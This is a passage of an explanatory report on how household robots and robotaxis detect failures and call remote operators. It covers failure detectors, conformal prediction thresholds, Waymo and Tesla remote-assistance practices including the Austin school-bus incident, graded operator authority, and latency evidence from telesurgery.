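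The paper compares this detector with other signals on tasks from the training data and on new tasks. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve. A score of 78 means that the detector ranks a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one 78% of the time, while guessing would score 50.

| Signal | Tasks in the training data | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 48 | 54 |
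| Disagreement among ten movements drawn from one policy | 71 | 71 |
| Novelty score from FAIL-Detect, adapted to use failures too | 80 | 71 |
| Distance to the most similar past successes and failures | 81 | 74 |
| Internal features, simpler of the two *SAFE* networks | 81 | 78 |

The entropy scores cover only the two policies that output tokens, but the detector using internal features averaged 77 on new tasks with those two. So entropy was close to useless here, which fits what Karli and colleagues found when they set a fixed limit on it. Sampling ten movements did better than entropy but slowed one policy by half and made another take more than twice as long. The internal-feature detector adds less than a millisecond.

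Even a score of 78 leaves many errors, and a home robot mostly faces new tasks. The researchers also ran 13 tasks on a real arm, where alarms went off after the policy froze or an object slipped from the gripper. They did not establish whether a detector trained on one robot works on another, or whether one trained in simulation works on a real robot. A company would also need recordings of failures. It could collect some safely with cheap plastic bowls, but it could not safely record failures that injure people, such as scalding.

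### Stalled progress

The simplest trigger is a lack of progress, as when the fork is still in the basket after two attempts. Jiang and colleagues used a rule that raised an alert if a walking robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The second condition detects a robot that keeps moving without making progress.

Household tasks need a less obvious measure of progress than distance. The detector in *Progress Probes P^2* (October 2026) estimates how far a task has advanced and compares this with the task's normal course. On a real robot, it separated successes from failures better than *SAFE*, without using labelled failures. Its performance varied by task. The researchers suspect that in some cases the policy's internal values change too little when something goes wrong, and they suggest combining these values with evidence of progress from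 the camera images.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) also found that combining signals helped. One of its two signals detected failures early. The other was generally more accurate, but the first worked better when the policy repeated an action endlessly or fell back on "default" movements that didn't fit the situation. Only the combination was reliable across tasks.

Checking for stalled progress detects the failure too late if a glass breaks on the first attempt. It also misses mistakes made while the task is progressing steadily, such as loading a wool jumper into the washing machine with the other clothes. A separate vision-language model that watches the recording could in principle notice the jumper. But *FailBench* (2026) compared thirteen failure detectors in September and found a weakness in distinguishing an object's rough movement from physical contact. Such a model may see a fork move and conclude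 that the robot is holding it, when the hand has only pushed it. Directing the model to the part of the recording that decides the outcome improved its judgement.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Most of these signals are on arbitrary scales, so a designer has to decide what value is too high. Conformal prediction sets this limit using past cases whose correct answers are known. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied it to a robot that plans with a language model and called the method KnowNo. The steps are the same for any language model, including the much better ones released since.

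1. Collect calibration cases. In each one, the language model lists four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a confidence, and a person marks the correct one.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option. If it gave the correct option 0.7, the score is 0.3. If it was confident in a wrong option, the score is close to 1.
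3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where N is the number of cases and ε is the failure rate that the designer will accept. With 400 cases and ε at 15%, this is the 341st score. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. In a new case, keep every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

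Suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.3, both remain and the robot asks. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead.

The method works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 possible positions in the ranking. The chance that it falls within the first 341 is 341/401, or just over 85%, and whenever it does, the robot keeps the correct option. This holds even if the model's confidence is badly wrong, because a worse model produces higher scores, which lower the bar for keeping options. The robot then keeps more options and asks for help more often. In an office kitchen, it needed help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM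 2 and would have needed it in 86% with GPT-3.5.

The guarantee covers the robot's choice of action but not how well it carries that action out. In the kitchen test, the robot had the right plan in 87% of cases but completed only 76% of tasks, because it sometimes made errors in the movement. The proof also assumes that the person always answers correctly, which makes q zero, as in Chow's rule.

The 85% is also an average over all cases, including those where the robot asked for help. If the robot acts alone in 33% of cases and all the permitted errors fall among them, it could be wrong in 45% of its unaided decisions (15 out of every 33) without breaking the guarantee. Nothing suggests that the errors in the experiment were so concentrated, but an owner who hears "85% guaranteed" would probably mistakenly assume that it applies to the decisions the robot makes alone.

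### Why a home can break the guarantee

The argument about ranks fails if the home differs from the places where the company collected its cases. Suppose the correct option had a confidence of at least 0.2 in 85% of cases in the test kitchens. In a home where the family keeps its pans in the oven, that might be true in only 60% of cases, so the robot would keep the correct option only 60% of the time. The calculation would not reveal the change.

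Karli and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. When they moved objects around and added new ones, the guarantee behind their entropy threshold no longer applied. The threshold still caught most steps where the robot needed help, but it raised so many false alarms that its overall accuracy was close to chance. Here the robot became overcautious, but a different change in the surroundings could just as well have made it overconfident.

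A company could collect fresh cases in each home, as Ren and colleagues suggest. Labelling 400 cases took the researchers an hour and a half for single decisions and about four hours for tasks with several steps, which is a lot to ask of a customer. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 cases, and a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999. With fewer, the position calculated in the third step is past the end of the list, so no finite limit is high enough and the robot has to ask every time. The method is therefore of little use for rare, serious injuries, which need the fixed rules described earlier.

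An alarm that runs throughout a task has many chances to go off by mistake. If each of 100 checks had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 99.4% of successful tasks would set off at least one. FAIL-Detect and SAFE avoid this by calibrating the threshold on entire successful runs, so that no more than a chosen share of similar runs should ever cross it. This limits unnecessary handoffs but not missed ones, because the calibration doesn't include any failures. Karli and colleagues instead set a threshold meant to limit missed requests to 20%. It met that target on familiar tasks but caused many false alarms.

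Kim and colleagues distinguish formal guarantees of safety from statistical evidence and from evidence that is only empirical. Conformal prediction offers statistical evidence, but in a home unlike the test kitchens, that evidence becomes only empirical.

### Choosing between a question and a takeover

KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it plans. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, February 2026) drops this assumption. Its policy first proposes ten sequences of movement, and a world model predicts what the cameras would show after each. A vision-language model describes these predicted results in words, then chooses the one that fits the instruction or outputs "none of the above".

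The researchers calibrated the choice on 80 cases with a target of 85%. If one result remains, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks a question, such as which bin the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, the policy can't do the task, and a person has to take the controls. The method distinguishes a need for advice from a need for teleoperation, which a single measure of uncertainty can't do.

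They tested it on a robot arm in 40 trials of putting a cup into one of two bins, and measured the share of steps at which a person intervened. They compared it with having a person watch and step in whenever she thought it necessary, and with a trigger based on disagreement among networks, as in *EnsembleDAgger*.

| Task | Uncertainty-aware steering | Person watches and decides | Disagreement among networks |
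|---|---|---|---|
| Cup into a bin | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Block into a hole | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Nut onto a peg (simulation) | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The advantage over disagreement is large in every task, but the advantage over a watching person is tiny in the block task. A question counts as a single step, though it could interrupt a resident as much as a longer intervention would, but the figures for the watching person leave out all the time she spent watching.

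Calibration reduced confident mistakes. In 20 trials with ambiguous instructions, the new system chose a movement that failed in two, compared with eight for an earlier system without calibration. The researchers then retrained the policy on the interventions, and its success over all 40 trials rose from 30 to 34. But failures in which the robot acted without calling for help also rose, from three to six. These numbers are too small to prove a trend, but a company should count missed handoffs separately from successes, since both can rise together, as they did here.

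The method would be harder to use in a home. It relies on correct predictions from the world model and accurate descriptions of the results. The test instructions also came from the same set as the calibration cases. The household, not the remote operator, would have to answer questions such as which bin the person meant.

### Calling only when help is useful

A robot that expects to fail should call the operator only if the operator can help. If a drawer is locked, for example, the operator won't be able to open it either. In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues reported that their exploring robot had learned to call mainly when it predicted that it would make little progress alone. In those cases, it called more often when it predicted that help would be useful.

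Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. Each completed three ten-minute sessions in random order: one with no alerts, one with alerts from the fixed rule about stalled progress, and one with alerts from the learned policy. They also had to check during every session whether the robot had labelled objects correctly.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
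|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (higher is worse) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned policy produced more exploration with fewer interruptions. Neither the differences in trust nor the drop in recovery time from 14 to 11 seconds was statistically significant. A robot that makes progress after an alert might have recovered by itself, so the researchers replayed 40 situations in simulation with and without help. With help, the robot explored 7.7 square metres more on average.

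The result is encouraging for home robots because the robot trained only in simulation and was then useful to real people outdoors. But progress is easier to measure in exploration, where the explored area never shrinks, than in a kitchen, where the number of clean plates on the shelf can go down. A robot that learned only from progress might also learn that calling about a hot pan is pointless, because the operator mostly tells it to wait, which adds no measured progress.

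### Why most calls can be unnecessary

Detectors look better in laboratories than they would in homes, partly because failures are more common in laboratories. Suppose a robot does 10,000 tasks and would fail at 100 of them. If its detector catches 80% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of the successes, the robot would call the remote human 575 times, 80 times for real failures and 495 times for false alarms. Only 14% of those calls would be necessary, and the detector would still miss 20 failures.

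The same detector gives very different results if the robot fails more often.

| Failures in 10,000 tasks | Calls | Share of calls that were necessary | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 575 | 14% | 20 |
| 500 | 875 | 46% | 100 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 80% | 400 |
| 5,000 | 4,250 | 94% | 1,000 |

The bottom row resembles the real-robot test in *SAFE*, which used 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each task. The second row resembles a robot that folds T-shirts with 95% success. As a robot gets better, a larger share of its calls for help will be unnecessary unless its detector improves too, and owners may find it more annoying even though it breaks fewer things.

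Reducing false alarms would do the most to raise the share of calls that are necessary. If the detector raised false alarms in 1% of successes instead of 5%, the robot in the first row would make 179 calls, and 45% would be necessary. Catching 95% of failures instead of 80% would raise the share only to 16%, but it would cut missed failures from 20 to 5.

Calling for help can be worthwhile even if most calls prove unnecessary. For the $40 bowl in the previous section, the robot should call if the chance of failure is above 6%. Before the alarm, the chance is 1%, so the robot should carry on. After the alarm, it is 14%, so the robot should call. If there is no alarm, the chance falls to 0.2%. The calls are worthwhile as long as each costs the household less than about $4.37, including the intrusion. For someone who hates having a stranger look into her kitchen, the cost may be higher than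 that.

### Confident errors

Measuring a robot's uncertainty doesn't help when the robot is wrong but confident. Suppose a policy is 99% confident in each of 1,000 tasks and is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its actual success rate. It will still fail at about ten of them. Because its confidence is the same for every task, a confidence threshold would trigger a call to the remote human in all 1,000 cases or in none. Better calibration can correct a confidence level that is too high, but it can't identify which of these tasks will fail.

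If the policy mistakes a wool jumper for cotton, all of these methods can miss the error. The output tokens have low entropy, and ten networks trained on the same photographs of laundry agree. Novelty is also low, because a jumper in a laundry basket is a familiar sight. Conformal prediction excludes "wash by hand", which has a confidence of only 0.01, and leaves a hot wash as the only option. Its guarantee permits some errors, including this one.

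A detector trained on past failures might catch a mistake that shrinks a jumper, but only if its training data included similar mistakes labelled as failures. That is unlikely when the jumper shrinks an hour after the robot has finished its work.

To catch errors that the policy is confident about, a robot needs evidence that doesn't come from the policy's judgement. If its gripper has closed completely, it isn't holding a fork, even if the policy is sure that it is. With a scale in its wrist, the robot could tell an empty saucepan from a full one. It could also read the care label on clothes before starting the washing machine, and ask the owner if it can't find one.

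## Advice or control: what robotaxis ask of remote staff

Before a robot can call for help, its maker has to decide how much the person who answers may do. On 3 February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven makers of self-driving vehicles how their remote operators work, and he later published the replies. Of the seven, only Tesla lets operators drive its cars remotely. The others limit operators to giving advice, although Waymo has a slow-speed tool that comes close to driving.

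### The industry's definition of remote assistance

The industry's standard vocabulary, SAE J3016, defines remote assistance as information or advice that a human elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) uses this definition in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), its account of an incident in Austin, Texas.

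A 2023 guide from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, adds that an operator can't take over the driving and that the vehicle's software alone determines how to carry out the operator's suggestion safely, according to Interiano (2026) in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Interiano's company, Aurora, makes driverless trucks and led the work on the definition.

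The definition depends on who controls the car's movement, not on how much the operator influences it. An operator who only answers yes or no can still decide whether the car moves. According to Waymo's letter, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the AVSC guide. Such an audit can show that operators only give advice, but not whether the advice is right.

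### How a car asks for advice

When a Waymo car's software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a pool of operators, and the system assigns it to someone certified for that type. The operator may only have to say whether anyone is still in the car, or may have to suggest a path around an obstacle. An answer takes seconds on average. The software keeps control in the meantime and may then use the answer, delay acting on it or reject it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

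Waymo says that its software resolves the vast majority of the questions it sends to remote staff before anyone answers. Those handoffs are unnecessary, but they do little harm because the car keeps working on the problem while it waits. A household robot could do the same by looking at a strange object from another side until someone answers. The questions the software can't resolve are probably harder than average, and the answers to them matter more.

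Motional's cars propose a plan to a remote operator. If a car meets unusual traffic controls while picking up a passenger, it stops and sends the operator its plan and a description of the situation. The operator can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area. The software checks the surroundings again before the car moves. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, the car stays in a safe state and Motional may send someone to it.

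| Company | What an operator may do | Direct control of movement |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | None |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve choices outside the car's pre-approved behaviour | None |
| Motional | Approve a plan, suggest another, or direct the car to a safe stop | None |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | None |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | None |
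| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | A 2 mph tool for clearing a traffic lane |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or send single commands | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |

Waymo's operators do not watch the cars for signs of trouble, so they cannot help with a danger that the software has failed to notice. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes. Software that does not recognise a closed lane has no trigger for requesting help, just as a home robot's policy has none when it mistakes wool for cotton.

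Waymo updated the software and enabled "more Remote Assistance capability" for cars that enter such zones, but did not say what operators could now do. Eleven more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 9 November. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

### When an operator may move the car

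Tesla's operators can restart a car's systems, unlock its doors, and nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards. If everything else fails, an operator may take direct control (teleoperation). According to Tesla's letter, this is allowed only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the operator can't drive it faster than 10 mph. Before handing over control, the car checks the connection and its own systems. Elsewhere, the letter says the car must be stationary when direct control begins, so it is unclear whether an operator can take over a slowly rolling car.

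A car traveling at the 10 mph limit could still badly injure a pedestrian. It has 25 times as much kinetic energy as it would at 2 mph.

Waymo's tool is for moving a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained operator can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. By February, nobody had used the tool outside training.

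Tesla allows teleoperation so that a car in a bad position can move without waiting for someone to reach it. A Waymo car in Austin had to wait for someone on 1 March, when it stopped sideways during a U-turn and blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), a police officer scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo and got in about 30 seconds later. He needed nearly another minute to switch off the software and drive the car away. The ambulance took another route, and police said the delay had no serious consequences.

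A Tesla operator might have moved the car sooner, but she would have had to try everything else first. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Axios that people have an amazing ability to "muddle through" new situations, which machine learning handles worst. An operator who may only give advice can't make full use of that ability.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the driver's side, were extended. The street has two through lanes in each direction, with no barrier separating opposing traffic. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

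An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the school bus, as Texas law requires, and was the first vehicle to do so. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car's software sent a remote operator the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the operator, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

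Waymo's cars had passed school buses before, for a different reason. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had sometimes calculated that a stopped Waymo car was blocking the bus and moved the car out of the way. Waymo had corrected this in all affected cars by 17 November 2025. On 12 January, the car waited correctly until a person's answer led it to proceed.

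The NTSB still marks its account of the Waymo school bus incident as preliminary and has not published a probable cause or explained why the operator answered "No", although School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) treats the cause as settled. The NTSB later added an incident from 25 March to the investigation, according to the radio station Talk1370.

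The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has also begun examining whether Waymo's 2025 correction worked, because most recorded violations came after it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

### Asking better questions

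The car's question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" is correct if either condition is false, so the software couldn't determine which one the operator meant. Unless the screen also offered "can't tell", an operator who saw the bus but couldn't make out its lights had no good answer. The traffic passing the bus may have added to the confusion.

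It would be safer to ask separately whether the red lights are flashing and whether a stop arm is out, and to have the car wait if either answer is "yes" or "can't tell". The screen should also warn the operator that "no" will send the car past the bus, because she may not realise that her answer about the lights decides whether the car moves.

One operator's answer may not be enough when a mistake could kill a child. Suppose the software estimates an 80% chance that a bus's signals are active, and operators answer correctly 98% of the time. In 1,000 such cases, the signals are active in 800, and operators wrongly answer "no" in 16 of them. They correctly answer "no" in 196 of the other 200. So 16 of the 212 "no" answers, or about 7.5%, are wrong.

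If a second operator also had to answer "no", and the two made mistakes independently, both would be wrong in only about one case in 3,000. But they would be looking at the same pictures, and if half the mistakes came from pictures that would mislead anyone, both would still be wrong in about eight of the 1,000 cases. A view from another camera, or from ten seconds later, would probably help more than a second opinion on the same picture.

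Waymo says its software may ask for advice even when it can confidently proceed, and calls this "a helpful safety redundancy". An extra check reliably adds safety only if all it can do is hold the car back. In Austin, the check released a car that was correctly waiting. For high-stakes questions, an operator should be able to hold the car alone but release it only if the software's own evidence supports releasing it. A bus with a jammed stop arm could then delay the car for a long time, so a senior operator would need the authority to settle such cases.

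### Can the software reject a wrong answer?

The companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would not follow dangerous advice. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Markey's office, argues that the school-bus case casts doubt on these assurances.

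The criticism is fair, but it applies to some kinds of advice more than others. In the video, Waymo's software could delay taking the suggested route because the car's sensors had detected the cyclist. In Austin, the software had queried the operator about whether the signals were active, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Waymo promises in its letter that the car will reject unsafe paths, but the operator in Austin supplied a false fact, and the software chose the path itself.

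The car could presumably still have braked for a child it detected in the road, and Waymo made a similar point about the earlier violations in its 2025 recall report. But the law requires drivers to wait because a child can step out from behind a bus too late for any car to stop.

Markey's office also asked whether the operator had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated pictures. Neither seems a likely explanation. The operator was in Michigan, and the concern about licences relates to Waymo's staff in the Philippines. Pictures a fraction of a second old would probably have shown the same signals, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove past.

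Markey's report also argues that if a car pulls over after losing its connection, it must depend on its operator. Aurora replied that its trucks stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Both can be true, since a truck may be safe without an operator and still be unable to finish its journey. A household robot could likewise wait safely without doing its chores.

Senator Edward J. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. His office has promised a bill that would set standards for operators' location and qualifications, network delay and reporting. Reporting could show how often operators give wrong answers, which matters because no company disclosed how often its operators intervene. But the other standards would not have improved the question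 the car sent in Austin.

### What carries over to a home

A robotaxi can already steer and brake, so when it gets stuck, it usually needs help interpreting a situation. A household robot can often identify the right action but can't carry it out. If it chose a bad grip on a cup, an operator could tell it to use the handle, but if the cup keeps slipping even with the right grip, the operator has to control the hand directly. Teleoperation would therefore be much more common in homes than on roads, at least until the robots improve.

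Motional's experience suggests how this could change. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. The share has since fallen to about 6% as its cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. A home robot that learns to pick up cups would likewise stop calling about them, and questions of judgement would make up more of its remaining calls.

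A robot that can't tell whether a letter is rubbish needs only an answer, but the fixed rule on irreversible acts requires that answer to come from a resident. The robot should ask "May I throw this away?" and show both sides of the letter. If the answer is unclear or nobody replies, it should leave the letter in a tray.

Something like the ambulance incident could also happen in a home, if a robot stopped in a narrow hallway just as paramedics arrived for a resident. Anyone there should be able to push it aside at once, without scanning a code or waiting for an operator.

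### A ladder of authority

These differences suggest that a household robot's operator should receive authority in steps. The figures below assume that the robot's hand normally moves at 50 centimetres a second. They are starting points for a manufacturer's tests and do not come from any standard.

| Step | Example | Who controls the movement | Speed limit for the hand | Force limit, beyond the weight of the load |
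|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | "Which cupboard do the bowls go in?" | The software | No movement until the answer, then the normal limit | The normal limit |
| Plan approval | Hold the basket with the left hand and pull with the right | The software, after approval | 25 cm a second | The limit shown in the plan |
| Single command | Move the hand back 5 cm | The software, on the operator's command | 5 cm a second | Stop at the first unexpected contact |
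| Teleoperation | Work the fork loose from the basket | The operator, within the robot's limits | 15 cm a second, starting from a standstill | 20 newtons, or less for fragile objects |

Speed limits for cars can't be used to set limits for robot hands. Tesla's lower limit of 2 mph is about 90 centimetres a second, which is slow for a car but fast for a metal hand near someone's face. In the table, the hand moves more slowly under teleoperation than under plan approval because the operator's commands arrive late and the software has less chance to correct them. Halving the hand's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter.

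The force limit can't simply fall the same way. The software often calls the operator because a gentle pull has failed, so the operator may need to pull harder than the software would. A pull of twenty newtons, roughly the weight of two litres of water, might free a fork but could easily snap the stem of a wine glass, so the limit has to depend on the object. The robot itself should enforce these limits, as Tesla's cars do with their speed limit, and the operator should not be able to raise them.

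Tesla's operators must exhaust every other option before they take direct control. A household robot should not have to try every lesser form of help first. If it has failed twice to free a fork, for example, asking questions would only waste time. It should start by giving the operator the least authority likely to solve the problem. The operator could request more, but the robot should grant it only if nobody is within reach, the connection is good and its arms are still. The household should also be able to forbid teleoperation altogether. Otherwise, a company that wants recordings for training would have a reason to go straight to direct control.

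The fixed rules about people, heat and blades apply at every step, including the first. Limits on speed and force control how the robot moves, but they can't prevent the harm from an operator's wrong answer. If a robot asks whether a hob is cold before putting a plastic bowl on it and the operator says yes, the robot should still measure the temperature itself or put the bowl somewhere else.

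## Delay and lost connections: telesurgery and remote driving

A remote operator sees where the robot's arms were a moment ago, and her commands take another moment to reach them. Before she can act, the robot has to detect a problem and she has to be free to respond. These delays limit how fast the robot's hand can safely move and which accidents she can prevent. Much of the evidence comes from surgeons who operate through robots in other cities and from people who drive cars remotely.

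### Where the time goes

The delay between a problem and its correction has six parts. The table gives illustrative times for a robot whose fork is caught in the cutlery basket. The last column assumes that the operator already has control and is watching.

| Stage | After a call | While she is already steering |
|---|---|---|
| The robot detects the problem | 2 s | – |
| The call waits for a free operator | 20 s | – |
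| Video reaches the operator | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| She understands the scene and decides | 6 s | 0.3 s |
| Her command reaches the robot | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| The arm responds | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Total | 28.35 s | 0.65 s |

Suppose signals spend 0.05 seconds in the network in each direction. The rest of the video delay comes from capturing, compressing and displaying the pictures. The network then accounts for less than half a percent of the delay after a call and about 15% of the delay while the operator is steering.

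Measurements of real equipment also show that the network can cause only a small part of the delay. Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, ran the video for a driving simulator on a single workstation. Before they added any network delay, a turn of the steering wheel took an average of 413 milliseconds (ms) to show on the screen. Neumeier (2023), in *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday’s Traffic Scenarios*, measured a median latency of about 31 ms during test drives on German mobile networks, but the latency varied too much for remote driving to be possible at all times.

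Machinery also adds delay. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), a remotely driven vehicle took up to 750 ms to follow a steering command, largely because of its control system and steering. The researchers considered it safe only below 20 km/h.

The network accounts for more of the delay over long distances. Tai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China*, measured a network round trip of 17 ms between hospitals 450 km apart and 53 ms between hospitals 2,200 km apart. Video coding and display took about 20 ms each on both routes. Aldousari, Almarzouq and colleagues (2025), in *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care*, described operations in which a surgeon in Shanghai treated patients in Kuwait City, and signals travelled about 28,000 km per round trip. Light travels through glass fibre at roughly 200,000 km a second, so distance alone accounts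 for about 140 of the 164 ms they measured in four of the operations, and only a shorter route or a closer surgeon could have reduced that part.

A household robot with an operator in the same country doesn't have this problem. Its maker would usually gain more from answering the robot's calls for help sooner than from speeding up the connection.

### How far the hand moves before a correction

Suppose a robot's arm is moving at 0.25 metres a second, and the round trip to the operator takes half a second. If she sees the hand heading for a glass and reacts instantly, the hand will still travel 12.5 cm (0.25 m/s × 0.5 s) before her correction arrives. If she needs 0.3 seconds to react, it travels 20 cm, and an arm that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs another 3 cm to stop.

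| Delay, including her reaction | Hand at 5 cm/s | Hand at 15 cm/s | Hand at 25 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 1.5 cm | 4.5 cm | 7.5 cm |
| 0.5 s | 2.5 cm | 7.5 cm | 12.5 cm |
| 0.8 s | 4 cm | 12 cm | 20 cm |

The limit of 15 cm a second suggested earlier for teleoperation is therefore too high near a wine glass if the connection is slow. The robot should measure the delay and lower its speed limit as the delay grows. If the hand may travel at most 2 cm before a correction, the limit is 2 cm divided by the delay, which gives 4 cm a second at 0.5 seconds and 2.5 cm a second at 0.8 seconds. Neumeier proposed a similar algorithm for cars, which suggests lower speeds as the delay rises, based on braking distance, curves and the gap to the vehicle ahead.

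Operators can also adapt by moving the robot's hand a little at a time and waiting for the picture to catch up. This is safer but slow. Reaching 30 cm in steps of 2 cm, with a wait of 0.8 seconds after each, adds 12 seconds. If the operator doesn't wait, the hand tends to overshoot. According to *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model*, small delays don't change how a surgeon approaches a target, but with longer ones the instrument starts to swing back and forth around it.

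### How delay affects surgeons

In telesurgery, a surgeon controls robotic instruments over a network. In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery* (2022), Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues tested 34 people, from medical students to experienced robotic surgeons, on four tasks with delays of up to 300 ms. Earlier experiments had used stationary targets, but organs move during an operation, so the team put the target on a platform that slid from side to side 12 times a minute.

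In the most complex task, participants passed rings from one robotic hand to the other and placed them on rods. This took 40.7 seconds with no delay, 47 seconds at 70 ms and 58.7 seconds at 150 ms, which is 44% longer than with no delay. Faults such as dropped rings didn't rise steeply until the delay increased from 200 to 300 ms, perhaps because people slowed down to avoid them at shorter delays. Nankaku and colleagues concluded that delays of up to 100 ms may be acceptable. But everyone tried the delays in increasing order, so practice may have hidden some of the effect, or tiredness may have exaggerated it.

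Other experiments suggest that surgeons can tolerate more delay. In *Effects of communication delay in the dual cockpit remote robotic surgery system*, eight senior surgeons and eight trainees operated on pigs with up to 200 ms of added delay. Neither group took significantly longer with the delay, although the senior surgeons tended to give lower ratings to delays of 150 ms or more.

As delay grows, each further increase adds more time to a task than the last. In *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization*, a suturing task took an average of 343 seconds with a 5 ms delay, 405 seconds at 300 ms, 517 seconds at 600 ms and 707 seconds at 900 ms. The researchers also tested a predictive digital twin, a computer model meant to compensate for the delay. At 900 ms it saved 69 seconds, only about a fifth of the time the delay had added.

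None of this gives a single safe limit for a home. An operator reaching for a plate on a shelf can wait for each new picture, so a delay of 300 ms mostly just slows the work. A cat on the worktop can move during that delay, which makes it more like the moving platform. The operator's skill also matters. In Nankaku and colleagues' experiment, experienced robotic surgeons with a delay of 100 ms were about as fast as complete beginners with none. A newly hired operator in an unfamiliar kitchen has no such experience to make up for the delay.

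### Recent long-distance operations

Surgeons first operated across the Atlantic in 2001, when a team in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. The round-trip latency was about 155 ms, according to *From the operating room to the cloud*. Long-distance operations remained rare for years, but there is now a randomised trial of telesurgery.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, assigned 72 patients with prostate cancer or kidney tumours to remote or local robotic surgery. Nine patients withdrew. All 32 remote operations succeeded, as did 30 of the 31 local ones; the other was postponed after equipment crushed one of the robot's cables. These results are encouraging, but 32 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%. The researchers aimed only to rule out a success rate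 more than ten percentage points lower for remote surgery than for local surgery.

*Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues, 2026) reports five operations between two sites only 5 km apart in São Paulo. The operations used the institution's existing wired network instead of a special line.

| Study | Operations | Remote patients | Distance | Average latency |
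|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | December 2023 to April 2024 | 32 | 1,000–2,800 km | 20–48 ms, depending on the route |
| Aldousari and colleagues | December 2024 and April 2025 | 5 | 6,935 km | 167 ms |
| Artifon and colleagues | February to March 2026 | 5 | 5 km | About 12 ms |

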